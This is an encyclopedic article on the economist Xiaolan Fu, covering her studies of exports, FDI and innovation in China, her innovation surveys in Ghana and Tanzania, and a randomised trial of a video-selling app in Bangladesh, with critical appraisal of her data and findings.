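# Xiaolan Fu, Oxford economist of technology and development

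## Education and early research on China's trade, to 2006

Xiaolan Fu (傅晓岚, born 1967) is a Chinese economist who holds the chair of Technology and International Development at the University of Oxford. She has studied how firms and countries that start out behind acquire technology and begin to innovate, first in China and later in Africa and South Asia. She founded Oxford's Technology and Management Centre for Development and since 2024 has directed Oxford Advanced Research Centres, the body that owns the university's research centre in Suzhou, China.

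Fu worked in business in China for five years before moving to Britain, according to the University of Oxford's profile *Xiaolan Fu*. By her own account, she took an MSc in International Business at Lancaster University and then a PhD in economics, which she completed in 2003. The economics department required its doctoral candidates to take the master's year. In a Lancaster alumni profile, also titled *Xiaolan Fu*, she says she learned that year to use econometrics, the statistical methods used in all her early papers. Her supervisor, V. N. Balasubramanyam, a specialist in trade and foreign investment, also became her co-author.

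She moved from Lancaster to the Centre for Business Research at the University of Cambridge as a Research Fellow and became a Senior Research Fellow two years later. In 2005 she won the Gate2Growth "European Best Paper" award from the European Commission and EFMD, a management education body. According to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, Gate2Growth's academic arm was a European network of scholars of entrepreneurship, innovation and finance.

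### The question of the thesis

Fu wrote her thesis on how trade and foreign direct investment (FDI) had affected China's economic development. FDI is a company's investment in a business abroad that it owns or controls, such as a factory. China began to open to both in 1978, and much of the export boom that followed was processing trade, in which factories import parts or materials, assemble them and export the finished goods. A 1988 government policy encouraged this trade and was called "two ends outside" because both the materials and the customers were outside China. Fu (2004) reports in *Limited linkages from growth engines and regional disparities in China* that by 1999 foreign-invested firms produced 45 per cent of the country's $195 billion of exports. Processing accounted for more than half of the total, and 91 per cent came from the coastal provinces.

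Incomes had clearly risen alongside all this, but it was less clear whether exports had made Chinese industry more productive or done much for people who lived far from the ports. Fu's first book, *Exports, Foreign Direct Investment and Economic Development in China* (2004), has separate chapters on employment, productivity, regional inequality and rural enterprises. In the concluding chapter, she argues that exports served China mainly as an outlet for labour and factories that would otherwise have stood idle, and much less as a source of productivity growth. She also holds exports partly responsible for the widening gap between regions. In her view, trade can bring development only where several preconditions are in place.

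### Why coastal growth did not spread inland

Fu's article on regional inequality, drawn from the book's seventh chapter, *Exports, FDI, Linkages and Regional Income Inequalities in China*, best shows how she worked. It starts with the growing gap between the coastal and inland provinces. Between 1990 and 1999, average output per head at constant prices rose from 2,132 to 5,204 yuan on the coast and from 1,280 to 2,497 yuan inland. The coastal average went from about 1.7 times the inland level to about 2.1 times.

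A boom on that scale could help the interior grow in several ways. Export factories may buy inputs from inland suppliers, which economists call a backward linkage, or sell components and equipment to other domestic firms, a forward linkage. Local competitors can pick up technology from the exporters. Migrant workers send wages home and may return with skills and savings.

Fu argues that processing trade weakened nearly every one of these channels. In one common form, the foreign client supplies and owns the materials and handles all the marketing, while the Chinese firm collects a fee for assembly. Inland suppliers therefore have nothing to sell to such a factory. The fee is low, and export processing was usually exempt from tariffs and taxes, so little money was left to circulate. Coastal exporters also competed directly with inland ones, and could combine the same cheap labour with foreign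 capital.

Fu cites survey evidence that the techniques foreign investors brought were on average only two years ahead of those already in use in China. Where the technology was more advanced, the foreign partner usually controlled it. Her example, from the economist Peter Nolan, is Shanghai Auto, which still could not compete as an independent carmaker after more than a decade as Volkswagen's joint-venture partner.

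Migration to the coast clearly brought the interior some benefit. About 22 million net migrants were working in the coastal provinces in 2000, and remittances made up about 4 per cent of household income in the regions they had left. But the migrants were young and better educated than those who stayed. About 60 per cent had nine or more years of schooling, compared with 43 per cent of the rural population. Few had much reason to return while the income gap persisted. Fu concludes that losing these workers may have harmed the interior more than the remittances helped it.

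She tested the argument in two parts. The first concerns spillovers, for which she used provincial data for 1990 to 1999. For the coast, she estimated how a province's economic growth varied with the growth of its exports, allowing for growth in its workforce and for investment. For the interior she added a measure of exposure to the coastal boom:

sᵢₜ = Σⱼ wⱼₜ · xⱼₜ / dᵢⱼ

Here xⱼₜ is the export growth of coastal province j in year t, wⱼₜ is that province's share of all coastal exports, and dᵢⱼ is the distance from its capital to that of inland province i. An inland province scores high when nearby coastal provinces with large exports are increasing them quickly. If coastal growth spreads inland, provinces with a high score should grow faster than expected from their own workers, investment and exports.

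Fu ran the estimates in three ways. The first compares each province with itself over time (fixed effects). The second does the same but predicts exports from earlier years' values, to avoid counting growth's effect on exports as part of exports' effect on growth. The third also accounts for the previous year's growth. The bracketed figures in the table are t-values, and by convention a value above about 2 means that chance is an unlikely explanation.

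| Method | Coast: effect of own export growth | Interior: effect of coastal export growth |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed effects | 0.106 (2.9) | 0.076 (1.1) |
| Fixed effects, exports predicted from earlier values | 0.129 (2.8) | 0.032 (0.7) |
| Dynamic, with previous year's growth | 0.032 (2.2) | 0.023 (0.7) |

On the first two estimates, a coastal province whose exports grew ten percentage points faster saw its economy grow a little over one point faster. On the third estimate, the difference was about a third of a point. The inland coefficients are on a different scale because the measure divides by distance, so only their t-values can usefully be compared. None is near 2.

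This does not prove that nothing spread. All three inland estimates are positive, and a sample of this size could hide a small real effect. A larger limitation is that the export variable covers every kind of export. The regressions therefore provide evidence on whether coastal exports helped the interior, but no direct evidence on whether processing trade was the reason they did not. For that, Fu relies on her description of how the trade worked, which is persuasive, but she did not compare provinces that did a lot of processing with provinces that did little.

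The second part of the test concerns migration. Across the coastal provinces, the ranking by number of migrants matched the ranking by exports almost exactly (a correlation of 0.93) and by FDI fairly closely (0.77). Fu then examined what affected the ratio of coastal to local income in 16 inland regions from 1995 to 1998. In her preferred estimate, a 1 per cent rise in the share of a region's people who had emigrated widened the gap by about 0.07 per cent, and a 1 per cent rise in coastal FDI relative to the region's own widened it by about 0.02 per cent. A 1 per cent rise in the urban share of employment narrowed the gap by 0.19 per cent.

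Migration and the income gap affect each other, since a wide gap is itself a reason to leave, as Fu confirmed with a diagnostic test. She addressed this by using the previous year's values to predict emigration, but that is a weak remedy over four years, when both migration and income gaps change slowly. The estimated effect is also small. If the estimate is right, doubling the emigrant share would widen the gap by about 5 per cent, whereas the ratio of coastal to inland income rose by roughly 25 per cent over the 1990s. Migration may have contributed, but on these numbers it is very unlikely to have been the main cause. Fu also had no reliable data on domestic capital, which had been flowing from the interior to the coast as well.

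Fu therefore advised the government to encourage investment in the interior and the growth of inland towns, rather than rely on workers to move to where the investment was. Using regional data for 1979 to 2003, Wei, Yao and Liu (2007) found in *Foreign direct investment and regional inequality in China* that FDI had been an important source of growth, and that its uneven distribution, rather than FDI itself, had widened the gap between regions. This differs less from Fu's finding than it appears to, because her FDI variable, the ratio of coastal to inland investment, also measures uneven distribution, and both findings favour more investment inland. Fu goes further, arguing that the type of investment matters, so that an assembly plant benefits its neighbours less than one would expect from its export figures.

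### Jobs without productivity

Although the boom did little for the interior, its main benefit to China as a whole was that it put people to work. Fu and Balasubramanyam (2005) made this argument in *Exports, Foreign Direct Investment and Employment*, using an idea of Adam Smith's that the economist Hla Myint had revived in 1958 as "vent for surplus". Standard trade theory assumes that a country already employs all its workers and machines, and gains from trade by shifting them to what it does best. In Myint's version, some workers and machines are idle because people at home cannot afford what they would make, and foreign demand puts them to use.

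Myint had in mind thinly populated countries with spare land or minerals. Fu and Balasubramanyam argued that China in the 1980s and early 1990s fitted the pattern because it had spare labour and factories, and that foreign investors provided the link to export markets. The 1995 industrial census gives the claim some support, as 54 per cent of colour television capacity and 40 per cent of steelmaking capacity were unused.

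For their test, Fu and Balasubramanyam studied township and village enterprises, rural businesses owned collectively by local communities or owned and run by peasants. These firms produced 48 per cent of China's exports in 1999. They also hired and fired according to demand, whereas state-owned firms kept millions of workers they did not need, so state-sector employment would not have shown the effect of exports. Using data for 29 provinces from 1987 to 1998, Fu and Balasubramanyam estimated how the number of workers responded to wages, output sold at home and exports.

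A 1 per cent rise in exports increased employment by 0.17 per cent, or about 213,000 jobs in a sector with 125.4 million workers. The same rise in domestic output increased it by a similar 0.195 per cent. At the pace exports grew between 1998 and 2003, the estimate implies about 3 million jobs a year. That figure applies the estimate to years outside the period it was based on, and it leaves out any jobs that state firms lost to the competition.

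In the same data, Fu and Balasubramanyam found that a higher export share went with more workers at a given level of output. If exporting had taught firms to use labour better, those that exported more of their output should have needed fewer workers to produce the same amount. Exports had absorbed surplus labour without making it more productive, as Myint's theory predicts.

This seems to conflict with their earlier work. Fu and Balasubramanyam (2002), in *Township and Village Enterprises in China*, used the same yearbooks for the same provinces and years, and found that a 1 per cent increase in exports raised productivity by about 0.15 per cent. They also found these enterprises far more efficient than state firms in the same industries, and attributed this to exposure to foreign markets and to managers whose pay depended on results. The two papers use different equations, and the later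 one does not discuss the discrepancy. The early work therefore does not settle whether exporting made rural firms more efficient.

Fu found no clear productivity gain from exporting across Chinese manufacturing as a whole. In *Exports, Technical Progress and Productivity Growth in Chinese Manufacturing Industries* (2004), Fu followed 26 industries from 1990 to 1997 and split each one's productivity growth into technical progress, where the best performers reach new levels, and efficiency gains, where the rest move closer to them. Export industries were on average more efficient to begin with, but a higher export share had no statistically significant effect on either kind of improvement. Fu's explanation is that firms competing on cheap labour have little reason to innovate, and that state support kept open weak firms that competition should have closed.

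### What the early work left open

That explanation fits some industries much better than others. Clothing and electronics both exported heavily, and foreign capital equalled 47 per cent of fixed assets in clothing and 39 per cent in electronics. Yet over the period, productivity fell by about 5 per cent a year in clothing and rose by about 12 per cent a year in electronics, the fastest growth of any industry in the study. Exposure to foreign markets and investors cannot by itself account for the difference. Research and development (R&D) spending did not explain it either, since its estimated effect across the 26 industries was statistically insignificant. Fu thought this was probably because Chinese firms used their R&D resources inefficiently.

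Fu's data covered provinces and whole industries, so she could see that productivity had risen but not what individual firms had done to raise it. She could not tell whether a firm's engineers had copied a foreign partner's methods, hired people away from it or developed something of their own. She also could not explain why some firms learned from their foreign partners while others, such as Shanghai Auto, were left dependent. In September 2006 she moved to Oxford, where she began to look for the answer in absorptive capacity, the ability of a firm or region to understand, adapt and use outside knowledge.

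## Oxford, the founding of TMCD and the study of Chinese innovation, 2006 to 2016

At Oxford, Fu joined the Department of International Development (ODID), also called Queen Elizabeth House. She became a fellow of Green College, which merged with Templeton College in 2008 to form Green Templeton. A Skoll Foundation biography describes her as University Lecturer in Development Studies and president of the Chinese Economic Association, an office she held in 2010–11. In April 2015 she testified before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. She was by then Professor of Technology and International Development, according to the commission's biography of her.

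### The Sanjaya Lall Programme

In 2008 Fu founded the Sanjaya Lall Programme for Technology and Management for Development within the Oxford Department of International Development. According to the department, the programme formally became the Technology and Management Centre for Development (TMCD) in 2012. It was renamed again in 2024, when its director changed. Some accounts date TMCD to 2008 because the programme began that year.

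Sanjaya Lall, who died in 2005, was an Oxford development economist from India who studied how firms in poor countries master technology. He held that they do so only through long and costly effort, which governments may need to support, whereas textbook economics tended to treat technology as something a firm could buy and use immediately. In *Selective Industrial and Trade Policies in Developing Countries*, Lall (2000) drew on East Asia's experience to argue that African governments should support selected industries, though far fewer than East Asia had, because governments can choose badly. He later argued that a poor country could not rely solely on either foreign investment or its own innovation, a conclusion Fu returns to repeatedly in her Oxford research.

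According to *About us*, the centre studied how technology moves between countries, how firms in developing countries build their own, and what industrial policy and better management can contribute. Outside grants paid for individual projects. The centre's CV for Fu, *Professor Xiaolan Fu*, lists £81,200 from the Economic and Social Research Council to study how China affected world prices of manufactured goods, and £102,000 for her part of a project on digital services in rural India. From 2012 the centre also surveyed firms in Africa.

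Much of the work on China was collaborative. The centre's *China Innovation & Entrepreneurship Programme* had partners at Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The centre also worked with Henry Chesbrough of the University of California, Berkeley, who had popularised "open innovation", the practice of combining a firm's own ideas with ideas from outside. It published results as working papers, and Fu wrote or co-wrote six of the eleven it lists under *Technology Transfer and Indigenous Innovation in China*.

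Fu was president of both the British and the European Chinese Economic Associations in 2010–11. In 2013 she became editor-in-chief of the *Journal of Chinese Economic and Business Studies*.

### Why foreign technology needs domestic research

Fu's early studies had found that industries equally open to foreign buyers and investors learned at very different rates. Absorptive capacity, a firm's ability to recognise and use what others have found, offered an explanation. The economists Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal had argued in 1989 that a firm's research builds this ability as well as producing new knowledge. A firm whose engineers have never worked on a problem will therefore learn little from a foreign partner that has solved it.

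With Carlo Pietrobelli of the Inter-American Development Bank and Luc Soete of the research institute UNU-MERIT, Fu applied this to national policy. They discussed the work at the programme's Oxford conference in May 2008 and published it in 2011 as *The Role of Foreign Technology and Indigenous Innovation in the Emerging Economies*, the introduction to a special section of the journal *World Development*. They acknowledge that there is a good case for relying on foreign technology, because innovation is expensive and risky, while an existing idea costs almost nothing to reuse. China had opened itself to such ideas, cutting its average tariff from 41 per cent in the early 1990s to 5 per cent in 2006. In 2007 it paid $8.2 billion in royalties and licence fees.

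They object that buying technology delivers less than it appears to. A factory can make better goods on an imported machine without learning how to design one. Much of the knowledge involved is tacit, meaning that people acquire it by working together rather than from manuals, and its owners may not want to share it. Most foreign research laboratories in China said they had no intention of working with local firms or universities, because they feared losing intellectual property. Imported technology may also be less productive where most workers are unskilled, because companies in rich countries design it for places with plenty of capital and skilled workers.

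The most direct test Fu and colleagues cite is Li's study of 21 Chinese high-tech industries from 1995 to 2004. Li found that spending on foreign technology raised innovation only in industries that also did their own R&D, whereas buying technology from other Chinese firms helped even those that did not. This is the pattern one would expect if absorptive capacity matters, though industries that do research may also differ from the rest in other ways.

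In *Foreign Direct Investment, Absorptive Capacity and Regional Innovation Capabilities*, Fu (2008) found something similar in the provinces. Foreign investment increased a region's capacity to innovate, and its effect on how efficiently the region innovated depended on the region's absorptive capacity and on whether it had the other assets that innovation requires. This innovation contributed to economic growth on the coast but not inland, much as her earlier work had found for exports.

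Foreign investment may, however, discourage the local research it depends on. Sasidharan and Kathuria, in the same special section, followed 1,843 Indian manufacturers from 1994 to 2005 and found that foreign shareholding was mostly associated with less R&D. Foreign competition increased R&D only in domestic firms founded after 1985. If that is right, a government cannot assume that domestic research will follow when it opens its economy. Fu and colleagues therefore recommend "walking on two legs", which means acquiring foreign technology while supporting domestic research.

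### What 53,981 firms showed

Fu and the economist Yundan Gong made the closest study of Chinese firms. In *Indigenous and Foreign Innovation Efforts and Drivers of Technological Upgrading* (2011), they used data on manufacturers from 2001 to 2005 to examine whose research had improved the technology of Chinese-owned firms.

A companion paper on the same years, Fu and Gong's *International and Intranational Technological Spillovers and Productivity Growth in China* (2009), describes the data and method in detail. The figures come from the government's annual industrial survey, which covers all state-owned firms and any other firm with a turnover above 5 million yuan (about $600,000). The method needs data on each firm for every year, which left 53,981 firms, 39,639 of them Chinese-owned.

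Within each industry, Fu and Gong estimated the most output that firms could obtain from given inputs, called the frontier, and how far each firm fell short of it. They could then split a firm's productivity growth in two, as Fu had once done for whole industries:

M = (E₂ / E₁) × √(F₁ × F₂)

M is the firm's productivity in the second year as a multiple of the first. E₁ and E₂ are its output in each year as a share of frontier output, so E₂/E₁ measures catching up. F₁ and F₂ are the factors by which the frontier rose, measured at the firm's first-year and second-year inputs respectively. If a hypothetical firm goes from 60 to 66 per cent of frontier output while the frontier rises by 5 per cent, its productivity is multiplied by 1.10 × 1.05 = 1.155. That is a rise of 15.5 per cent, about two-thirds of which comes from catching up.

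Fu and Gong then estimated how each part of productivity growth in Chinese-owned firms varied with R&D by other firms in the industry, both Chinese and foreign. They reached four main results:

- Chinese-owned firms, especially private and shareholding companies, led the frontier in low- and medium-technology industries. Foreign-invested firms led in high technology.
- R&D by Chinese firms across an industry was the main force pushing the technology of Chinese-owned firms forward.
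- R&D by foreign-invested firms in the same industry had a statistically significant negative effect on that progress.
- Foreign investment did raise the general level of technology, through the imported machines and equipment that came with it.

Fu and Gong had expected the division between industries. China had many unskilled workers, so its firms had reason to develop methods that made good use of them, and those methods suited clothing better than electronics. The companion paper shows that firms with foreign capital, including capital from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, had 33 per cent of turnover in manufacturing as a whole and 79 per cent in the high-tech electronics and telecommunications industry.

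The harm from foreign R&D is the more surprising result. Fu and Gong suggest that foreign firms hired away the best researchers, took customers from local competitors and had few dealings with local firms that might have learned from them. This is plausible because foreign-invested firms increased their R&D spending by 38 per cent a year between 1998 and 2004, compared with 25 per cent for Chinese-owned firms, although the data do not track researchers' moves between firms.

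It also seems to contradict the provincial finding that foreign investment makes a region more innovative. Both can be true if much of the region's innovation takes place inside the foreign firms. However, Chen, Li and Shapiro, who studied nearly 40,000 high-tech firms over almost the same years, found that Chinese firms launched more new products in places where innovative foreign firms clustered. Perhaps a foreign laboratory helps nearby firms but hurts its competitors. *Productivity Spillovers from FDI in the People's Republic of China*, a later study of firm data, attributes the conflicting results in this field, including those of Fu and Gong's companion paper, to differences in years, methods and definitions of productivity.

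The data also have weaknesses. Fu and Gong included only firms that reported in all five years, which left out those that foreign competition had closed and the new private firms that may have learned fastest. Five years is also a short time for research to produce results. In the companion paper, the share of firms doing R&D is identical to four decimal places in 2004 and 2005 in many industries. One year's figures were probably used for the other, which would leave four years of real information on the most important variable. The claim that foreign R&D held Chinese firms back is much less secure than the finding that Chinese R&D helped them, which fits the other evidence well.

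### The three stages of *China's Path to Innovation*

Fu brought this study together with others from a decade of research in *China's Path to Innovation*, which Cambridge University Press published in February 2015. In the book's *Introduction*, Fu (2015) asks how China upgraded its technology so quickly and how it can move from imitation to innovation. She divides her answer into three stages.

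In the first stage, China learned mainly from abroad. Fu and Gong's results concern this stage, as does a study of exports by Chinese-owned firms between 2000 and 2007. Foreign processing factories passed on useful information about export markets, which helped Chinese firms export, but exposure to the factories' technology made those firms less likely to export. In high-tech industries, export success came mainly from firms' own innovation, scale and productivity.

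The second stage was about building domestic capacity. In optical fibre and cable, where much of the know-how is tacit, firms learned mainly from their own R&D, other Chinese firms and universities, and less from imported equipment and licences. Chinese universities helped firms adopt advanced technology but contributed little to groundbreaking inventions. Fu also used a survey of 1,400 manufacturers to study what firms do when they lack money or skills, or face weak institutions. Foreign-invested firms were the most likely to look for outside ideas and partners, and state-owned firms the least.

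In the third stage, which was still under way, China was trying to lead. Fu found that among 819 Chinese firms between 2006 and 2008, those that collaborated with foreign partners tended to have more novel products, and that foreign customers were the most useful partners. She also compared countries' patents and found that China lagged mainly because it used its research resources inefficiently. She therefore recommended stronger competition, better pay and appraisal for researchers, better management of research funds, and more spending on R&D and education.

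Fu's stages are better understood as changes of emphasis than as separate periods, because they overlap more in her evidence than in the chapters. Her firm data for the first stage run to 2007 and those for the third begin in 2006, so she was observing different kinds of learning at about the same time.

A national innovation system is the set of firms, universities, public bodies and rules that produce and spread new technology in a country. Fu calls China's an open national innovation system because it builds its own research capacity while drawing on foreign knowledge, investment and partners, and changes the mix as the country develops. She argues that the state, private firms and multinationals each lead in different parts of the economy. This description is broad enough to fit many countries that trade and do research. Fu's more specific claim is that foreign knowledge, investment and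 partners yield little without domestic research capacity, and she had good evidence for it.

Her main examples of Chinese companies learning abroad are two telecoms equipment makers, the private Huawei and the state-owned ZTE. Both set up subsidiaries in rich countries, and Fu traced how knowledge travelled from these back to headquarters and on to other subsidiaries, a process she calls reverse learning. The companies learned from customers, partners and other parts of their own groups. Huawei used what it knew about customers to build a department for solving their problems, which Fu thought its larger Western competitors were too bureaucratic to copy. Both companies were successful, and Fu did not compare them with any that tried reverse learning and failed, so her research cannot show how often it succeeds. The Oxford Department of International Development now lists Huawei among the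 centre's funders.

### The book's reception and Fu's testimony

The management scholar Johann Peter Murmann welcomed the book in *Review of "China's Path to Innovation" by Xiaolan Fu*. He wrote that few researchers had gone beyond picking out striking companies, and he thought the book gave an excellent overview of the scholarly literature.

Much of the data, however, was already old when the book appeared. Fu's overview of R&D spending runs to 2012 and her comparison of patents to 2011, but several of the main firm studies end in 2005, 2007 or 2008. Their age matters because she used them to describe the present. In *China's Policy and Strategy for Technology and Innovation*, her written evidence to the US-China Commission on 22 April 2015, Fu (2015) stated which kinds of firm are the technological leaders in each group of industries. She based this on the chapter drawn from Fu and Gong,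 whose data were ten years old. In the same testimony she cautioned that two other studies, on state-owned firms, were somewhat dated.

Fu's *China's Path to Innovation* also appears to give little space to individual state research programmes. Its index has entries for industrial policy, government policy on open innovation and coordination in policy-making, but none for named programmes such as the 863 Programme, through which the government had funded advanced technology since 1986.

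In her testimony, Fu explained that China's five-year plans name priority industries and leave ministries to work out the policies. State-owned firms, universities and institutes receive most of the plans' funding, yet private and foreign-invested firms spend more on R&D than state-owned firms and get more innovation from it. She thought it too early to say whether the plans had made China more innovative. In solar power, they had helped create a strong capacity for manufacturing but not yet for innovation.

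The index also has no entry for national security, and Fu's testimony offers less evidence on this subject. She told the Commission that Chinese companies met more objections abroad than companies from other large emerging economies. She thought some discrimination might be involved and suspicion of at least some of the companies was not well justified. Her evidence was that companies invested abroad for commercial reasons. In a 2010 survey in Guangdong province, more than three-quarters of the firms that had invested in developed countries said they wanted new markets, and more than three-quarters said they wanted advanced technology and management knowledge. The second figure would do little to reassure a government worried about losing sensitive technology, and Fu did not examine any of the disputed cases.

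She advised the United States to be confident in its own strengths, to do more joint research with China under lighter regulation, and to help China enforce intellectual property rights. She wrote that the gap between the two countries remained significant and would not be easy for China to close. Oxford's news report on the hearing, *Xiaolan Fu Testifies at US Congressional Hearing on China*, instead gives the impression that China would soon catch up.

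Security concerns later affected the companies Fu had studied greatly. In 2018 the United States banned American companies from supplying ZTE, forcing it to halt its main operations until it reached a settlement. In 2019 the United States also restricted exports to Huawei. An open innovation system depends on other governments allowing supplies through, and Fu writes little in her book about what happens when they refuse.

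## Research in Africa and Bangladesh and advice to the United Nations, 2012 to 2025

Fu had concluded from her work on China that a country gains little from foreign technology unless its own firms can understand and adapt it. China had many firms with research departments, but poorer countries have very few, and many of their businesses are informal, meaning they operate without official registration. In 2012 Fu began a project called the Diffusion of Innovation in Low-Income Countries (DILIC) to find out where such firms get new ideas.

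Britain's Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC) and Department for International Development (DFID) paid for the project through a joint programme on growth, DEGRP. The main fieldwork took place in Ghana, which had been a low-income country until recently, according to DEGRP's *Diffusion of innovation in low-income countries*. Fu's partners there were researchers at the state-run Science and Technology Policy Research Institute (STEPRI).

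The team found little earlier research to build on. Zanello, Fu and colleagues (2013), in *The diffusion of innovation in the private sectors in Low-income Countries (LICs)*, started with 7,385 studies and found relevant evidence in 81. Fu, Zanello and colleagues (2014), in *Innovation in low income countries*, argued that innovation is a means of development and not something that arrives once a country is rich. They were answering doubts that it mattered much in countries short of food, clean water and health care. Innovation can, for example, make medicines and farming methods cheaper and help small businesses grow.

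### Measuring innovation in Ghana

Patents and research spending, the usual measures of innovation, would have captured almost no innovation in Ghana. Fu and her colleagues instead used the broad definition in the Oslo Manual, the international guide to innovation surveys. It counts any product, production process, management method or marketing method that is new to the firm. A tailor who buys a kind of sewing machine that is new to her business has innovated, even if her competitors already own one. They also asked firms whether each innovation was new to the country or to the world.

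Between November 2013 and January 2014, interviewers questioned more than 500 firms in all ten regions of Ghana about the previous three years. They asked respondents whether their firm was formal or informal, and checked the answer by looking around the premises. Informal firms had an average of five workers, compared with 55 at formal firms. Five per cent of informal firms had internet access, compared with 41 per cent of formal ones.

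| Share of firms that introduced | Informal | Formal |
|---|---|---|
| Any innovation | 72% | 90% |
| A new product | 34% | 60% |
| A new process | 51% | 80% |
| A new management method | 20% | 31% |
| A new marketing method | 21% | 40% |

Most of this innovation was imitation and adaptation. About four in five innovating firms had introduced only things that were new to the firm itself, and 3 per cent of all firms reported a product new to the world. Sixty per cent of innovators had changed a product because customers asked them to, 46 per cent had copied another company's idea with some modification, and only 3 per cent had developed anything in a research department. Yet the changes mattered to the businesses. One Ghanaian entrepreneur told the team, "I survive because I innovate", and new products brought in about half of 2013 turnover at the firms that had them.

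Fu calls this under-the-radar innovation, meaning innovation that firms in low-income countries make under tight constraints and that standard measures miss. It spreads mainly through personal contact. Four-fifths of the informal firms belonged to a cluster of nearby businesses, where members exchanged technical information and cooperated on prices. Fu and colleagues found only 19 firms that had worked with a university, and 68 per cent of the others said they had no university connections.

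The survey found that 78 per cent of all firms sampled were innovating. The true rate across Ghanaian business is probably lower, because the team deliberately chose industries known for innovation, including textiles, metalwork and food processing, and sampled at random only within them. The report nevertheless describes the survey as representative.

The survey also relied on what firms reported about themselves. A respondent who called a product new to Ghana might not have known of a competitor's, and few small workshops are likely to keep accounts that would confirm what share of sales came from new products. Some of the published figures also conflict. In one chart, 24 per cent of firms had introduced a management innovation of any kind, while in another, 39 per cent had introduced one that was new to the firm. The survey is good evidence that small Ghanaian firms often change what they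 make and how they make it, but weaker evidence of how often they do so.

### Innovative but unsupported

Fu brought this work together in *Innovation under the Radar* (2020), which also draws on a second round of interviews with about 500 Ghanaian firms in 2015–16, a survey of 300 firms in Tanzania, 30 detailed case studies and research on digital innovation in Kenya. The results from Tanzania were similar to those from Ghana. In *Innovation under the radar as a response to constraints*, Fu and Zanello (2020) found innovation in formal and informal firms across all sectors in both countries, and firms often made several small changes at once.

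Another chapter, *Women Entrepreneurs and Innovation in Ghana* (Fu, 2020), compares businesses run by women and men in the 2013 data. Women were less likely to introduce new technology or products new to the market but more active in adopting new marketing methods, so a survey limited to technology would have missed much of their innovation.

Fu (2020) argues in the book that African firms innovate, but without support. The first Ghana survey supports this fairly well. Firms named a lack of skills, credit and customers as their main obstacles, and many barely knew which government programmes existed. Informal firms that had formally collaborated on innovation ranked public research institutes as their most valuable partners, but there were only 22 such firms.

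Fu also argues that this kind of innovation will not be enough for Africa to leapfrog the gap with richer countries, especially as digital technology and automation advance. Her evidence makes this plausible. About 60 per cent of the innovations in the Ghanaian survey originated within Ghana, and many were copies. Copying within Ghana spreads existing knowledge but adds none from abroad. Foreign companies could bring in new knowledge, and their innovations were more novel, but only about 4 per cent of the surveyed firms had a foreign investor.

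This fits Fu's conclusion about China, but it is harder to tell how much support would achieve, because the surveys record what firms did and what they considered obstacles. A firm that blames a lack of credit might not innovate more if it had a loan.

In an endorsement for the publisher, the economist Justin Yifu Lin wrote that African countries will grow as dynamically as other successful emerging economies once their constraints are gone. That is more optimistic than Fu's evidence supports. Most of the praise on the publisher's page is of this kind, and some comes from people close to the work, such as George Essegbey of STEPRI, who had helped to write the 2014 report.

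In the independent review there, from *Choice*, a magazine for academic libraries, D. Mitch called the book a "useful entrée" to Fu's research and recommended it. Luc Soete, who had written with Fu before, also praised it. He noted her admission that she might have misread some results because she knew too little of Africa's history, culture and diversity.

### A randomised experiment in Bangladesh

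Fu's next large project, the Inclusive Digital Model, began in 2018 with further ESRC funding. She led it with Pervez Ghauri of the University of Birmingham. The project tested a way to help poor people earn money by sharing their skills online.

According to the Oxford Department of International Development's *Researchers develop short video app targeted at most marginalised*, the team first studied Kwai, a Chinese short-video app with 300 million daily users in 2020, two-thirds of them rural. With the SBK Foundation, a Bangladeshi charity, they then developed a similar app called Haate Haat, or "hand to hand". People who cannot read or write can post videos on it, and sellers pay no commission. Every video has an equal chance of reaching viewers, so newcomers do not have to compete with celebrities.

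The team tested the app in a randomised controlled trial, which assigns help by chance so that later differences between the groups are likely to be due to that help. The Oxford Department of International Development's *‘Hand to hand’ app helps poorest with COVID impact* describes the trial. The researchers recruited people in two poor wards of Dhaka, the capital, and two in the smaller city of Bogura. They trained a randomly chosen group to use the app, while a control group received no training. The trial ran from October 2019 to April 2021, so it became a test of how well people coped with the pandemic.

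Most people who received the training used the app to sell handicrafts, clothing, food or farm produce, and one performed stand-up comedy on it. Incomes fell in both groups, but less among the people with training. In *Digital Technology and Inclusive Development During Global Crisis* (*Research Policy*, 2025), Lu, Ghauri and Fu attribute the smaller fall to better employment and more people running businesses.

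The project's estimates changed considerably between the early results and the journal article. *The role of digital technology in improving the lives of marginalised communities* (Fu, Ghauri and colleagues, 2021), a policy brief, reports the early results. *New research shows how technology can help support marginalised communities* (University of Portsmouth, 2025) reports the journal article's results.

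| Account | Sample | Fall in household income, compared with control group | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues, policy brief | 1,104 households | 5.6% smaller | Fall in personal income 28.9% smaller |
| Oxford Department of International Development | 2,430 households | 10.8% smaller | 2.7% more likely to keep a job, 3.1% more likely to keep a business |
| University of Portsmouth, on the journal article | 2,974 participants | 9.6% smaller | Entrepreneurship 3.1% higher |

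In *Towards equalized AI*, a 2025 article for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, Ho wrote that Fu had found that communities with digital tools suffered 30 per cent less economic loss during COVID-19. That is about three times the journal article's estimate for household income, 9.6 per cent, which is the better figure to use. Ho's figure probably comes from the 2021 brief, which reported 28.9 per cent for individuals' own income, based on an earlier analysis. Ho also describes the beneficiaries as women and young people in rural areas, but the trial's participants lived in city wards.

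Even that figure is ambiguous. If incomes in the control group fell by 30 per cent, for example, a fall 9.6 per cent smaller would be 27.1 per cent, a modest benefit. A fall 9.6 percentage points smaller would be 20.4 per cent, a much greater benefit. The university's summary uses the first wording but does not give the size of the control group's loss.

Random assignment makes this stronger evidence of cause and effect than the African surveys provide. But the treatment combined an app with training, and the control group received neither. Oxford TMCD (2021) reports that users also became confident with other apps and learned to look for jobs and market information. The gains may therefore owe as much to general digital skills as to Haate Haat. People also reported their own incomes, and those who had received free training may have been inclined to answer favourably. The researchers were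 also testing an app they had helped to create, and the 2021 brief lists Kuaishou, the company behind Kwai, among the project's supporters.

### Influence on policy

The best-documented influence of Fu's African research is on how others measure innovation. In 2016 the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency, used the DILIC survey method to study food processing in Uganda. In the University of Oxford's *Transforming global and national policies on innovation in Low Income Countries (LICs)*, a WIPO official explains that the agency chose the method because it suited informal businesses better than existing surveys did. STEPRI's researchers also trained colleagues in Tanzania to use it.

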